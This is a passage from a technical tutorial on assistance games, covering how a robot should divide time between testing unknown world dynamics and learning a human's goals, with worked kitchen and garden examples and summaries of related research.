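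The planner has the true dynamics. Laidlaw and colleagues write that AssistanceZero uses a learned model of the environment, but that model covers only the goal and H's behaviour. During the search, the program uses the rules of the game to calculate the next state from both players' actions. This is reasonable in a block world where placing a block always works. A robot with an unfamiliar trolley would need a fifth output to predict the next state, and errors in that prediction would build up over a long search.

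MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of the rules, is an obvious starting point but would need changes. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it assumes a fully visible state and a deterministic next state, and neither assumption holds in an assistance game. A single learned prediction of the next state, like any best estimate, would also leave the search unable to calculate the value of experiments. For that, the search would need several models to sample from, or a network whose predictions change as the simulated history grows.

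### Games that one round of reasoning can solve

In some games, nearly all of this effort is unnecessary. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of games that the players can solve with a single round of reasoning about each other. The reasoning starts with an H who acts as if she were alone and an R who interprets her on that basis and responds. H then chooses her action knowing how that R would respond, and R interprets her as someone who chooses in this way.

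They prove that the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game under two conditions. The first is that no opening action is best for H under more than one goal, so that a single action reveals her goal. The second is that the team can take these actions and still get as much reward as if R had known the goal from the start. The proof takes the limit in which H and R are perfectly rational.

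In the block-building example, both conditions hold, and R builds the right shape from any prior. If R modelled H as acting alone, it would fail when the prior was below one third. The test used two shapes and a simulated human, so it is better as an illustration of the theorem than as evidence of how common such games are.

The trolley is a counterexample when it starts on the centre tile, its wheels roll straight and all four corners are equally likely. There is a code that wastes no pushes: H could push up for the top-right corner, right for the bottom-right, down for the bottom-left and left for the top-left. But one round of reasoning doesn't find it, because up and right are equally good first pushes for the top-right corner, and the symmetry of the floor keeps them equal at every step of the reasoning. The players would need to agree on the code in advance, which the coordinator does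 for them.

Both conditions depend on the dynamics, because the algorithm checks them using values computed with $T$. To check whether an action is free, it compares the action's value with the best value available to a team that knows the goal. To check whether the best actions overlap, it uses the values of an H working alone. Given those values, the check is quick. For one state of the trolley game, it involves $4\times5\times5=100$ combinations of corner and actions.

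When neither player knows ω, the theorem still applies if the hyper-state replaces the state, because the two games are equivalent. The players are then compared with a team that knows the goal but not ω, and an action loses nothing compared with that team only if it gives up neither reward nor a chance to learn about ω. If both conditions hold, H's first move reveals the goal, and the players are left with an ordinary Bayes-adaptive problem. That problem may still be hard, so the method loses much of its speed advantage.

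Small errors in the estimated dynamics can also break exact ties. In the block example, H has two equally good placements for one of the shapes. If R thinks that one of them fails 1% of the time, then under R's model a perfectly rational H working alone would always start with the other. The two players may then reason from different starting points, even though their models barely differ.

### Choosing a solver

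It makes sense to look for a free identifying action first, because the check takes little computation when the values are already available. After that, the choice of solver depends mainly on whether the designer can list the goals and the possible dynamics, and on what each agent knows. In the table, "small" means a problem like the trolley with a short list of wheels or one slip probability, "medium" means count tables with a goal list short enough to sample from, and "large" means that nobody could list the goals. The entries for large problems are proposals that still need testing, except where the dynamics become known.

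| Information case | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows ω | Exact recursion over tiles, remaining goals and counts | Tree search with one sampled model per simulation, and factored counts if possible | A network like AssistanceZero's, with several learned models of the dynamics |
| H knows ω | Malik and colleagues' update over pairs (θ, ω) | Tree search with separate averages for H for each pair (θ, ω) | A learned model of H that takes both θ and ω as inputs |
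| R knows ω | Search over both players' prescriptions | R announces ω, then a solver for known dynamics | R announces ω, then AssistanceZero |
| Both gather private evidence | Share readings after every move, then search over the newest ones | Share readings before each move where possible, then tree search | R plans against a learned model of H |
| H is mistaken about ω | Exact POMDP against a fixed model of H | Tree search that also samples what H believes | R plans against a learned model of H, trained on people with similar misconceptions |

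## Dividing time between testing the world and learning from the human

When R knows neither the dynamics nor the goal, it must learn both, and it often can't do so in the same step. In the formal game, R sees every move H makes, even while R is running a test. But the test can occupy equipment she needs or take up her attention, and then she does nothing informative during that step. The designer needs a common measure for what R learns from tests and what it learns from H. Bits, the obvious choice, can lead R to seek the wrong information.

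### Value of information and information gain

The entropy of a belief $p$, $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures uncertainty in bits. A belief spread evenly over two goals has one bit of entropy, and one spread evenly over four has two bits. The information gain of an observation is how much it lowers the entropy on average.

The value of information is the amount by which an observation raises expected reward. If $o$ is the observation, $d$ is a plan for the rest of the task and $U$ is expected reward, then

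$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb E_o\big[\max_d U(d\mid o)\big]-\max_d U(d).$$

If making the observation takes a step, the designer also has to subtract what that step could have earned.

Even an observation that carries many bits of information can have no value. Suppose H wants either coffee or soup, with equal probability, and one look at what she does identifies the right drink or food 80% of the time. That look reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722, a gain of 0.278 bits. A second, independent look would yield another 0.18 bits. If the first look pointed to coffee, a second that agrees raises R's confidence to 94%, and one that disagrees brings it back to 50%. R would not do better by switching to soup in either case, so the second look is worth nothing unless R also has time for a third.

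### A ten-step example

Making coffee requires the grinder and the espresso machine, while making soup requires the blender and the hob. Each machine has two unlabelled buttons, each equally likely to be the one that starts it, and R has to find the right one before using the machine. A test takes one step and reveals which button works, so it yields exactly 1 bit. The kitchen has room for only R or H at a time, so at each step R either tests a machine or stands back and watches H.

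R has ten steps and makes one delivery, which ends the task. A correct delivery earns 1 for each remaining step, and a wrong one earns nothing.

| Plan | Bits | Steps used | Chance of the right goal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all four machines, never watch | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Test any three machines, never watch | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Guess a goal and test its two machines | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
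| Test all four machines, then watch | 4.28 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Watch, then test the two relevant machines | 2.28 | 3 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The best plan without watching earns $0.5\times8=4.0$, and the best plan with one look earns $0.8\times7=5.6$. The look therefore raises the reward by 1.6, even though it uses a step. Testing the other two machines as well would lower the reward to 4.0, because each of those tests uses a step worth 0.8 and can't change what R delivers.

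A robot that always picks the observation with the most bits tests machines first, because a test gives 1 bit and watching H gives 0.278. It watches H only after it has tested every machine. If it has three steps to learn before it must deliver, it tests three machines. Any three machines include both of those needed for one dish, so it can always deliver something, and it earns 3.5 on average. The best plan also takes three steps and gathers fewer bits, but it earns 5.6.

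In a real house, R might never run out of things to test. If the human has one of four equally likely goals, R can learn at most 2 bits about which one it is, however long it watches. The full Dirichlet table for the trolley has 15,625 counts, and R could keep refining them for years. Under a rule based on bits, R would nearly always have more to learn about the dynamics.

In this example, the values of the tests also don't add up the way bits do. Testing only the grinder has no value, because R can't make coffee with just a grinder. A planner that evaluates one observation at a time would therefore assign no value to any test, even though two tests together make the full reward possible.

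If the kitchen had room for both of them, R could watch H while running its first test. R would turn out to need that test half the time, so it would earn at least $0.8\times7.5=6.0$ in expectation. Changing the kitchen's layout can help R as much as improving its planner.

### How much H's actions can convey

H has a similar problem when she knows the dynamics. In the trolley example, she can indicate a corner with one push, but she needs two to indicate both a corner and a kind of wheel. Each of her five actions can convey at most $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits, while the corner takes 2 bits and the combination takes 3.58.

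The chain rule for information gives the trade-off for any single action:

$$I(\theta;a^H)+I(\omega;a^H\mid\theta)\;\le\;\log_2|\mathcal A^H|.$$

The first term is the information H's action conveys about the goal, and the second is what it adds about the dynamics for someone who already knows the goal. If H's first push fully identifies the corner, it can add at most 0.32 bits about the wheels, and if it fully identifies the wheels, it can add at most 0.74 bits about the corner. H should usually convey the corner first, because R can learn it only from her.

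R can sometimes learn about both the dynamics and H's goal from one action. Suppose H knows what the kitchen buttons do, and she starts the grinder during R's one look. R learns that she probably wants coffee and also which button starts the grinder. It then needs only one more test, and the expected reward rises from 5.6 to $0.8\times8=6.4$.

Other kinds of feedback convey less. *Learning Preferences* (2022) points out that a person's comparison of two trajectories gives the robot little information, whereas a demonstration shows it an action at every step. An answer to "this one or that one?" carries at most 1 bit. The thesis therefore has the robot ask the questions it expects to yield the most information. That works well when every question is about reward, but it gives the wrong priorities if questions about reward compete with tests of machines.

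People can answer questions about the dynamics too. *RENEW* (2026) trains a model of the dynamics on people's judgements of which imagined trajectory looks more realistic. People can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall without knowing the reward function. These answers save R some tests but take up H's time. R also has to make clear whether it is asking about realism or preference, because a person asked which outcome she prefers may well choose the one where the robot goes through the wall and arrives sooner.

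When there are more goals than actions, some goals have to share an action, and choosing which ones is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward in the long run. This limit holds even though that game has no world dynamics and its assistant sees the reward after each round, two advantages that R lacks here.

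### What exact Bayesian planning does about it

A Bayesian can object that the robot in the kitchen went wrong only because it was maximising the wrong objective. In the recursion for $V(s,b,n)$, learning has value only through the later reward it makes possible, so a planner that solves the recursion exactly finds the 5.6 plan without any special rule. If the planner's prior is correct, no other policy would give R more reward on average. Any harmful crowding out must then come from a bonus for exploring, a planning horizon that is too short, or a bad prior.

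The best amount of exploration varies a lot from task to task, so a fixed rule is risky. Guez and colleagues stress that the right amount depends on the reward lost by exploring, the horizon and the agent's uncertainty. A low discount factor makes exploration less worthwhile because the benefits come too late to count for much.

In the kitchen, the best choice depends strongly on the horizon. With $N$ steps in total, watching once earns $0.8(N-3)$ and guessing earns $0.5(N-2)$, so guessing is better with four steps and watching is better from five onwards. R could also watch twice, and a third time if the first two observations disagree. This earns $0.896N-3.84$, which is better than watching once only from 16 steps onwards.

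Each of the three causes of crowding out is easy to reproduce in the ten-step version:

- Suppose R receives a bonus of λ for every bit. An irrelevant test loses 0.8 in reward and gains 1 bit, so with any λ above 0.8 R tests all four machines. A bonus just above 0.8 on bits about the goal alone would leave the plan unchanged, because a second look yields too few bits to pay for its step.
- Suppose R plans only one step ahead. Neither a test nor a look earns anything immediately, so even a tiny bonus decides the matter, and R starts testing.
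- Suppose R wrongly believes that a look names the right goal less than 57% of the time. It then never watches H, and earns 4.0.

A bad prior over the dynamics can also waste steps. If the green button starts every machine and R assumes that all the machines share the same start button, R needs only one test and earns 6.4. If R instead treats each machine as a separate unknown, it tests two machines and earns 5.6.

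Thompson sampling can also over-explore. Guez and colleagues explain that it tends to give optimistic values to parts of the world the agent knows little about, so the agent explores them even when the likely reward doesn't justify it.

A designer might still be unhappy with the Bayesian optimum. In the kitchen, R stops learning about the goal when it is 80% sure, so one delivery in five is wrong. If both dishes needed the same two machines, R could also run both tests before its look without losing expected reward, though it would then spend the first two steps with no idea what H wants. The planner maximizes only expected reward, and the designer's reward function may leave out something that matters, such as whether H will keep using a robot that gets her order wrong.

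The designer can add a requirement, for example that R must be at least 90% sure of the goal before it delivers. In the kitchen, R then keeps looking until the looks favoring one goal outnumber those favoring the other by two. The expected reward falls from 5.6 to about 4.8, and the share of wrong deliveries falls from 20% to about 6%. This is easier to judge than a bonus, because the designer can compare the lost reward with the drop in wrong deliveries.

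### Changing the world to make H's behaviour informative

So far, testing the world and learning from H have mostly competed for time. They can also help each other, because R's influence on the world affects how much R can learn from H's behaviour. If the coffee and the soup ingredients are in the same cupboard, R can't tell which H wants when she walks towards it. But if R can arrange for them to be in different places, her first step may show which she wants.

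*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this effect. The learner doesn't know or observe the shared reward. At the start of each episode, it commits to a policy and announces it, and the human responds. The learner's policy is part of the human's environment, so the learner designs that environment when it chooses a policy. It infers the reward from her responses across several environments.

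They prove that if the human responds optimally and the learner can create any transition function, her response in a single well-chosen environment can identify the reward function up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects which policy is best. They acknowledge that this much control over the transitions is a very strong assumption. For learners with less control, they give an algorithm that keeps every reward function consistent with the responses so far, picks one, and plays the best policy for it. Its average regret, meaning the average reward it loses compared with the best policy, goes to zero if wrong reward functions eventually predict wrong responses.

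They tested the idea in two simulated settings. In the first, a learner and a simulated human move a cart around a 7×7 grid to collect three rewards, which gives 392 states. The human chooses the direction, and the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart at each step. The second uses random decision problems with 200 states and four actions for each player. They compared their learner with one that saw the human respond only to its initial policy.

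In both settings, the interactive learner's regret fell well below the other learner's within a few episodes. It also did better when the human made mistakes and the learner saw only her path, not her whole policy. More observations in the same environment helped, but observations in new environments helped much more. The results are curves averaged over five or ten runs, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their exact size.

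Both players in this work know the transition function, so the learner understands every environment it creates. A robot that doesn't know where a door leads can't tell what H reveals by choosing it. The same limit applies to *CRED* (2026), which chooses the transition function to make people's preferences between trajectories more informative. The results support giving R influence over the world, but they don't show how much of the benefit remains while R is still learning the effects of that influence.

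R may have a reason to run some tests before watching H. Suppose the kitchen has a sliding door that would separate the coffee things from the soup things, so that watching H once would be enough for R to identify H's goal with certainty. R needs one step to work out how the door moves. If R tests the door, watches once and tests two machines, it uses four steps and earns 6.0, compared with 5.6 without the door. Testing the door is worthwhile even though neither dish needs it and R learns nothing about the goal from the test itself.

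### Learning the dynamics first and asking about reward later

Many methods go further and learn the dynamics before they ask the human anything. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call theirs ReQueST. It has three stages:

1. The agent collects data by acting at random, without the user, and learns a model of the dynamics.
2. It uses the model to invent trajectories, and the user labels each transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent learns a reward model from the labels.
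3. It plans with both models.

Ideally, the second stage would choose the trajectories with the highest value of information. Reddy and colleagues say they can't compute this because it would require an expectation over all possible trajectories under the best policy for each updated reward model. Instead, the agent looks for four kinds of trajectories: those on which several reward models disagree, those with very high predicted reward (to catch mistakes it would otherwise exploit), those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike any the user has labelled.

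In Reddy and colleagues' navigation test, the agent learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered one after training. Agents that asked only about places they had visited ended up in the trap 75% of the time. The conditions favoured the idea being tested, because the researchers deliberately placed the trap where those agents would rarely go during training, and the users were simulated.

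Testing everything first makes sense in ReQueST because the agent explores while the user is doing something else, so testing takes no time away from labeling. The model of the dynamics can also serve many later tasks. In the ten-step kitchen example, testing everything first does badly because every test takes a step that R could have spent watching H or serving her.

When Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, exploration and feedback no longer had separate budgets, because people did the exploring to keep it safe. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around a simulated 3D world, and one contractor per round spent a total of 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of a video was. Learning the dynamics therefore took 94% of the human time. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to explore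 rather than just collect the apples, which were the actual goal. This helped the dynamics model but meant that the contractors' movements revealed little about the task.

The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average and had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The experiment shows that the approach can work with people. The study wasn't designed to find the best way to divide a fixed number of hours, so it doesn't establish that 16 to 1 is a good ratio.

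A few early tests of the dynamics can also make what R later learns from H more reliable. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how errors in the dynamics model carry over into the learned reward. If R asks H about a trajectory that couldn't happen, or misjudges what her action would have done, R may learn the wrong reward.

#### How much exploration is enough for any goal?

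Theorists study the extreme case under the name reward-free exploration. An agent explores without seeing any reward, then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy for it without exploring further. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that, in the worst case, this takes on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|L^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

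episodes, where $L$ is the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ is the reward the agent may fall short by. The bound allows the dynamics to differ at each step of an episode. An earlier algorithm already achieved this rate, so the bound can't be improved except for constants and logarithms.

If the agent knows in advance that the reward will come from a fairly short list, the leading term drops by a factor of $|\mathcal S|$, to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|L^3/\epsilon^2$. For the trolley, that factor would be 25. This is a strong reason to get a rough idea of what H wants before exploring widely.

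The rate for a single known reward is the same as for a short list, but these bounds ignore constant factors. Once R has a list of four corners, learning the right one can still reduce the exploration it needs. In the kitchen, knowing the goal halves the number of tests, and with only ten steps that is the difference between 5.6 and 4.0.

Preference-learning methods differ in when they explore and when they ask for feedback. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) collects all its exploratory trajectories before asking for preferences between them, so that many people can answer at once. The older methods it describes alternate between collecting trajectories, asking for feedback and updating both models. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) falls between these approaches, collecting trajectories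 in batches and choosing the most informative comparisons from each. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) is the closest to watching first in the kitchen example, because its learner knows neither the transitions nor the reward but starts with a set of existing preferences and uses them to guide its exploration.

For a household robot, alternating between testing and watching H is probably the best default. While H is out, R can test the equipment it would need for any likely goal. It can then watch her, and leave the more specialised tests until it has a better idea of what she wants.

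### Exploration bonuses in practice

Exact planning is infeasible for most real problems, so many systems add a reward bonus for uncertainty. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains several reward models on human feedback and gives the agent extra reward where their predictions differ. This encourages the agent to try behaviour that the feedback hasn't yet shown to be good or bad.

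Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, add a bonus for uncertainty about the dynamics as well. Their planner scores an imagined trajectory by summing, at each step,

$$\hat r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_d$ measure how much the reward models and the dynamics models disagree, and the λs set the size of each bonus. It also adds the predicted value of the final state, with a bonus for uncertainty about that. The program adjusts the λs during training and stops using the bonuses when it has used up its budget of human feedback.

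The experiments tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a door and hammering a nail. A program with access to the true reward answered the preference questions in place of a person. The full method also favours questions about trajectories that look promising but uncertain. The table gives the success rate, averaged over training and all ten tasks.

| Version | Average success (%) |
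|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| Full method without the reward bonus | 75.5 |
| Full method without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| Dynamics bonus only, with the same choice of questions | 70.8 |
| Reward bonus only, with the same choice of questions | 67.7 |
| No bonuses and ordinary choice of questions | 62.6 |

Curiosity about the dynamics helped here, apparently more than curiosity about the reward. This doesn't contradict the kitchen example, because exploration and feedback again had separate budgets. The agent received the same number of answers however it spent its time, so exploring the dynamics could only change which trajectories the questions were about.

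The bonuses may have interfered with each other on one task, in which the arm had to sweep an object into a hole. The success rate was 31.4% with only the dynamics bonus, 20.3% with only the reward bonus, 4.0% with both, and 36.4% with the third bonus added. Each figure comes from about five runs, with standard errors of 12 to 22 points, so the drop to 4.0% may be noise. Finding out how often bonuses displace reward learning would require repeating the test with a shared budget, where each exploratory step means one fewer observation of the human.

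### Scheduling tests and checking the log

The examples above suggest a few working rules for harmless tests. A test that R can't undo needs separate treatment.

- Before each test, R should be able to name a decision that the result could change. If every likely result leads to the same plan, and the test won't make later tests or looks more useful, R should skip it.
- When tests and looks share a budget, R should usually watch H before running tests that only some goals need. Tests that every goal needs can come before or after.
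- R should use the time when H is away or busy for tests, because they then displace nothing.
- If a test would make H's behaviour much easier to interpret, it should come before the look, as with the sliding door.
- If the planner needs a bonus, the designer should express it in units of reward and compare it with what a step can earn. In the kitchen, a bonus of 0.8 per bit is already the limit.
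- If H knows the equipment, it is often quicker to ask her to start a machine for a task she actually wants done than to ask for a separate demonstration.

Designers can use a log of R's beliefs and actions to check whether the schedule is working. The clearest sign of a problem is a long period in which R becomes more certain about the dynamics but no more certain about the goal, even though H was there and ready to act. Another is a series of tests on machines that none of the likely goals requires. If H keeps stepping aside, repeats the same action several times or spends most of her moves demonstrating equipment, R is probably taking up time she could use to show what she wants.

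We can also tell from R's mistakes whether it needs to spend more time testing the world or watching the human. If R carries out its deliveries perfectly but brings the wrong thing, it has tested too much and watched too little. If it mostly chooses the right goal but jams the machines, it needs more tests.

R's belief about the goal may stay flat even when nothing is wrong, because H's actions were uninformative or because watching H longer wasn't worth the extra steps. To check, the designer can take R's beliefs from a suspicious point in the log and run a slower planner from there, with a longer horizon and no bonus. If the slower planner would have watched H where R ran a test, the difference between the two plans' expected rewards estimates how much reward R lost by testing. The slower planner uses the same prior, however, so this check can't detect when a bad prior causes testing to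 crowd out learning from H. To detect that, the designer has to compare R's predictions with what H and the machines actually did.

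## How unknown dynamics distort what the human's actions say about reward

The reward R should infer from H's actions depends on the outcomes she expects from them, so R can observe every action correctly and still infer the wrong reward if either of them is wrong about the dynamics.

### A detour round the grass

Every morning H walks from the kitchen door to the shed. The direct route crosses a patch of grass, and today she walks around it. She may dislike grass, or the grass may be slippery. R needs to know which, because it is about to put her breakfast table on either the grass or the terrace.

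Here θ is whether she dislikes grass, and ω is whether the grass is slippery. Suppose that all four combinations are equally likely, that H knows the state of the grass, and that she goes round it with these probabilities:

| | Slippery grass | Firm grass |
|---|---|---|
| H dislikes grass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H is indifferent | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After one detour, the probability that she dislikes grass is

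$$\frac{0.9+0.9}{0.9+0.9+0.9+0.1}=0.64.$$

The same calculation also raises the probability that the grass is slippery to 0.64, although nobody has walked on it. R can't store these two beliefs separately, because the product result holds only when H doesn't know ω.

R now drives onto the grass to test it. If the grass is firm, the probability that H dislikes grass rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=0.9$. If it is slippery, the probability falls back to 0.5, because she would have gone round whatever her tastes. In the kitchen, testing the machines competed with watching H, but here the test makes the walk R has already watched more informative. It gives R 0.13 bits about her tastes on average, whereas the same test before her walk would have given none.

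Watching her again helps R little if it doesn't know whether the grass is firm. A second detour raises the probability only from 0.643 to 0.664, and no number of detours can raise it above two thirds, because three of the four combinations predict detours equally well. If R knows that the grass is firm, two detours raise the probability to 0.99.

If the grass turns out to be slippery, R can spread sand on it, tell H that the grass is now firm, and watch her next walk. If she detours again, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if she walks straight across, it falls to 0.1.

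A robot that had never considered that the grass might be slippery would put the probability that H dislikes grass at 0.9 after the first detour and 0.999 after the third. If the grass is slippery, the correct probability is 0.5 no matter how many detours she takes. The robot's mistake about the dynamics leads it to misjudge H's preferences, and each further detour makes it more confident in that misjudgment.

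### When H is wrong about the grass

Now suppose that H is wrong about the grass 30% of the time, whatever her tastes, and acts on what she believes. If R tests the grass and finds it firm, an indifferent H would have gone round with probability $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9=0.34$. The probability that she dislikes grass is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.34}=0.73.$$

A robot that assumes she knows the truth still arrives at 0.9. If the grass is slippery, the correct figure is 0.58 instead of 0.5, since she may have thought the grass was firm and avoided it because she disliked it.

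If H's error rate is ε, finding firm grass gives R a probability of $0.9/(1+0.8\varepsilon)$. At ε = 0.5 she is only guessing, and the probability is 0.64, the same as before the test. Testing the grass therefore helps R understand H only if her beliefs correlate with its actual condition.

More data doesn't correct the error of a robot that assumes H knows whether the grass is firm. If she never checks, her false belief persists. After three detours round firm grass, that robot is 99.9% sure that she dislikes the grass, but the correct probability is 77%, and more detours won't raise it. R learns more if it tells H that the grass is firm. If it does so after the first detour and she believes it, a second detour raises the correct probability from 73% to 96%, while a walk straight across lowers it to 23%.

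As with the mistaken H and her trolley, R has to track θ, ω and the dynamics $\hat\omega$ that H believes in. If $\hat\omega$ stays fixed, the update is

$$b'(\theta,\omega,\hat\omega)\;\propto\;b(\theta,\omega,\hat\omega)\;\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta,\hat\omega)\;T_\omega(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R).$$

H chooses her action based on her beliefs about the dynamics, which may differ from the true dynamics that determine the next state. The prior connects the two by specifying how often a person like H is right about the dynamics.

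### Inferring what H believes about the world

The 30% is a guess, and R would do better to estimate H's beliefs from her behaviour. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for this. They assume that a person picks good actions more often than bad ones, but judges them using her own internal model of the dynamics. They give her tasks whose reward they already know, then search for the internal dynamics that make her actions most likely.

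The method fits a separate set of action values to each task and penalises values that violate the Bellman equation under a single internal model of the dynamics, shared across all tasks. An ordinary algorithm for learning dynamics would not work here, because it fits the transitions that happened rather than those the person expected when she acted.

R cannot work out what H believes about the dynamics from one task. If it only ever sees her walking to the shed, it can explain anything she does by supposing she believes every step leads straight there. Seeing her do several tasks with different goals rules this out. R can also assume that any outcome she expects from an action is one that some action could really produce, as if she had mixed up the buttons. In tests with simulated users, this assumption helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effects were less consistent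 when the mix-up varied from place to place.

In the garden, a suitable known task would be a race to the shed, where only speed counts. Suppose H races as if she were indifferent to grass, whatever her tastes. R has seen her take one detour and knows that the grass is firm, so it starts with a probability of 0.73 that she dislikes grass. If she runs straight across in the race, she probably believes the grass is firm, and the probability rises to 0.87. If she runs round it, she probably thinks it is slippery, and the probability falls to 0.55.

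Reddy and colleagues tested the two-step approach to reward in a simulated 7×7 grid, where the user was wrong about what the direction buttons did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what they did, learned the wrong rewards. When the researchers first estimated the user's beliefs about the buttons and gave them to the same algorithm, it learned accurate rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step approach. The researchers connect this to a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann on how hard it is to deduce both a person's preferences and their way of going wrong from the same behaviour.

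Their experiment with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Twelve people each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. The program chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics, and the settings that best explained how people played had a slower game than the real one. Players were acting as though they had more time than they did. For each key press, the assistant then worked out where the player expected to go and took the action whose real effect came closest to that:

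$$a=\arg\min_{a'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\hat\omega}(\cdot\mid s,a^H)\,\big\|\,T_\omega(\cdot\mid s,a')\big).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the expected and the real distributions over next states are.

People landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The assistance also cut the average speed by 30%. The study didn't compare it with a program that only slowed the lander down, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from inferring the players' beliefs correctly. The study also didn't try to infer anyone's reward, so the evidence on inferring reward comes from the simulated grid.

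The method also requires the real dynamics, which R doesn't know. If R wrongly believes that the grass is firm and sees H go round it in a race, it will wrongly conclude that she has a false belief about the grass. R has to stay uncertain about ω and $\hat\omega$ together, and none of these experiments tested that.

### People who are still learning, and people who forget

H's beliefs also change as she gains experience. Suppose she walks straight across the grass, slips, and goes round the next morning. R saw the slip and knows that the grass is slippery. If R assumes that her beliefs never change, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to her disliking grass, whichever beliefs it thinks she holds. If her first belief was equally likely to be right or wrong, and she learned the truth when she slipped, the correct probability is 0.17. It is lower because somebody who disliked grass would probably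 have gone round on the first morning too.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) investigated how much such changes reveal. In its smallest example, a simulated person chooses between two actions. One usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the results are swapped. A learner doesn't know at first which action yields which fruit, so her first choice reveals nothing about her tastes. If she then repeats an action that gave her an apple, she probably likes apples. When ε is one half, both actions are equally likely to yield either fruit, so an expert's choices reveal nothing, but a learner still reveals her preference by how she reacts to the fruit she got.

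A second environment was designed so that an expert would behave the same way under all four possible reward functions. An observer who watched the expert therefore learned nothing about the reward, while one who watched a fairly reliable learner for 500 rounds became almost certain of the right reward function. In a more natural 5×5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, the learner was more informative than the expert when both made many mistakes, and less informative when both were reliable.

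These gains depend on knowing that the person is learning. In the grid, each reward function started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an observer who assumed she was an expert gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%. The earliest demonstrations misled this observer most. Observers who allowed for learning but got some details of the learning process wrong still did well in most cases.

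Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before researchers record their behaviour. That is sensible if the observer assumes a fixed policy, but if the observer models learning well, practice could discard some of the most informative behaviour. Their simulated learners were also simple, updating estimates of each action's value from the rewards they received without an explicit model of the world. A real person can learn from a single slip or from watching R cross the grass.

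People also forget, and *More Than Irrational* models this by including the user's distorted memory in the hidden state. Her old memories can change after the event. She acts sensibly on her current memory, but her belief is no longer a simple update of her previous belief, so an exact calculation has to consider every sequence of memories she might have. The paper approximates this calculation by sampling possible values for how fast she forgets and possible memories for each, then giving more weight to combinations that predict her next action.

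They tried the method in a simulated T-shaped maze, where the user sees an object in one room and has to remember it when choosing an arm of the T. The program estimated the user's memory accurately from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use the estimate to decide whether to give a hint or direct advice. In the garden, H needs a reminder if she has forgotten that the grass dried out, but if she dislikes grass, she needs her table on the terrace. The method is untested on forgotten dynamics, because the program in the maze knows how the world works and the user's errors concern only the world's current state.

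### When R's tests change what H does

R's tests can change the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Suppose testing the grass takes R all morning and leaves ruts. H may rake the ruts flat, keep off the grass while R is working there, or wait at the kitchen door until R has finished. If R's model of her leaves out these reactions, R will try to explain them by her preferences, and may conclude that she enjoys raking, dislikes grass or likes standing at the door.

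Ignoring R's effect on H can cause an error as large as any in the earlier examples. Suppose that H, who again knows the state of the grass, walks around it with probability 0.9 whenever R is working on it, whether or not she dislikes grass. R can then learn nothing about her tastes from the detour, so the probability that she dislikes grass should stay at 0.5. If R ignores its effect on her, it raises this probability to 0.64 when she walks around the grass, and then to 0.9 if its test finds firm ground. The 0.9 would have been correct if she had taken the same walk before R started work.

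The mistake can reinforce itself. Once R believes that H has no use for the grass, it sees little harm in testing there again, which makes H avoid the grass even more.

A full CIRL solution doesn't have this problem, since H's policy can depend on everything R has done. The problem arises when R plans against a fixed model of H, particularly one learned from people who had no robot working around them. R can reduce the risk by learning about her route only from mornings without tests. A designer can also choose the test mornings at random and compare her routes on the two kinds of morning. An H who dislikes grass goes around it on 90% of both kinds of morning, while an indifferent H with firm grass goes around it on 90% of test mornings and 10% of the others.

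With the right model, H's reactions are useful evidence. If she fills in the rut by the flower bed and leaves the one by the compost heap, she probably cares more about how the flower bed looks. But this inference has the same weakness as the first one, because she may have left the second rut because she believes rain will level it.

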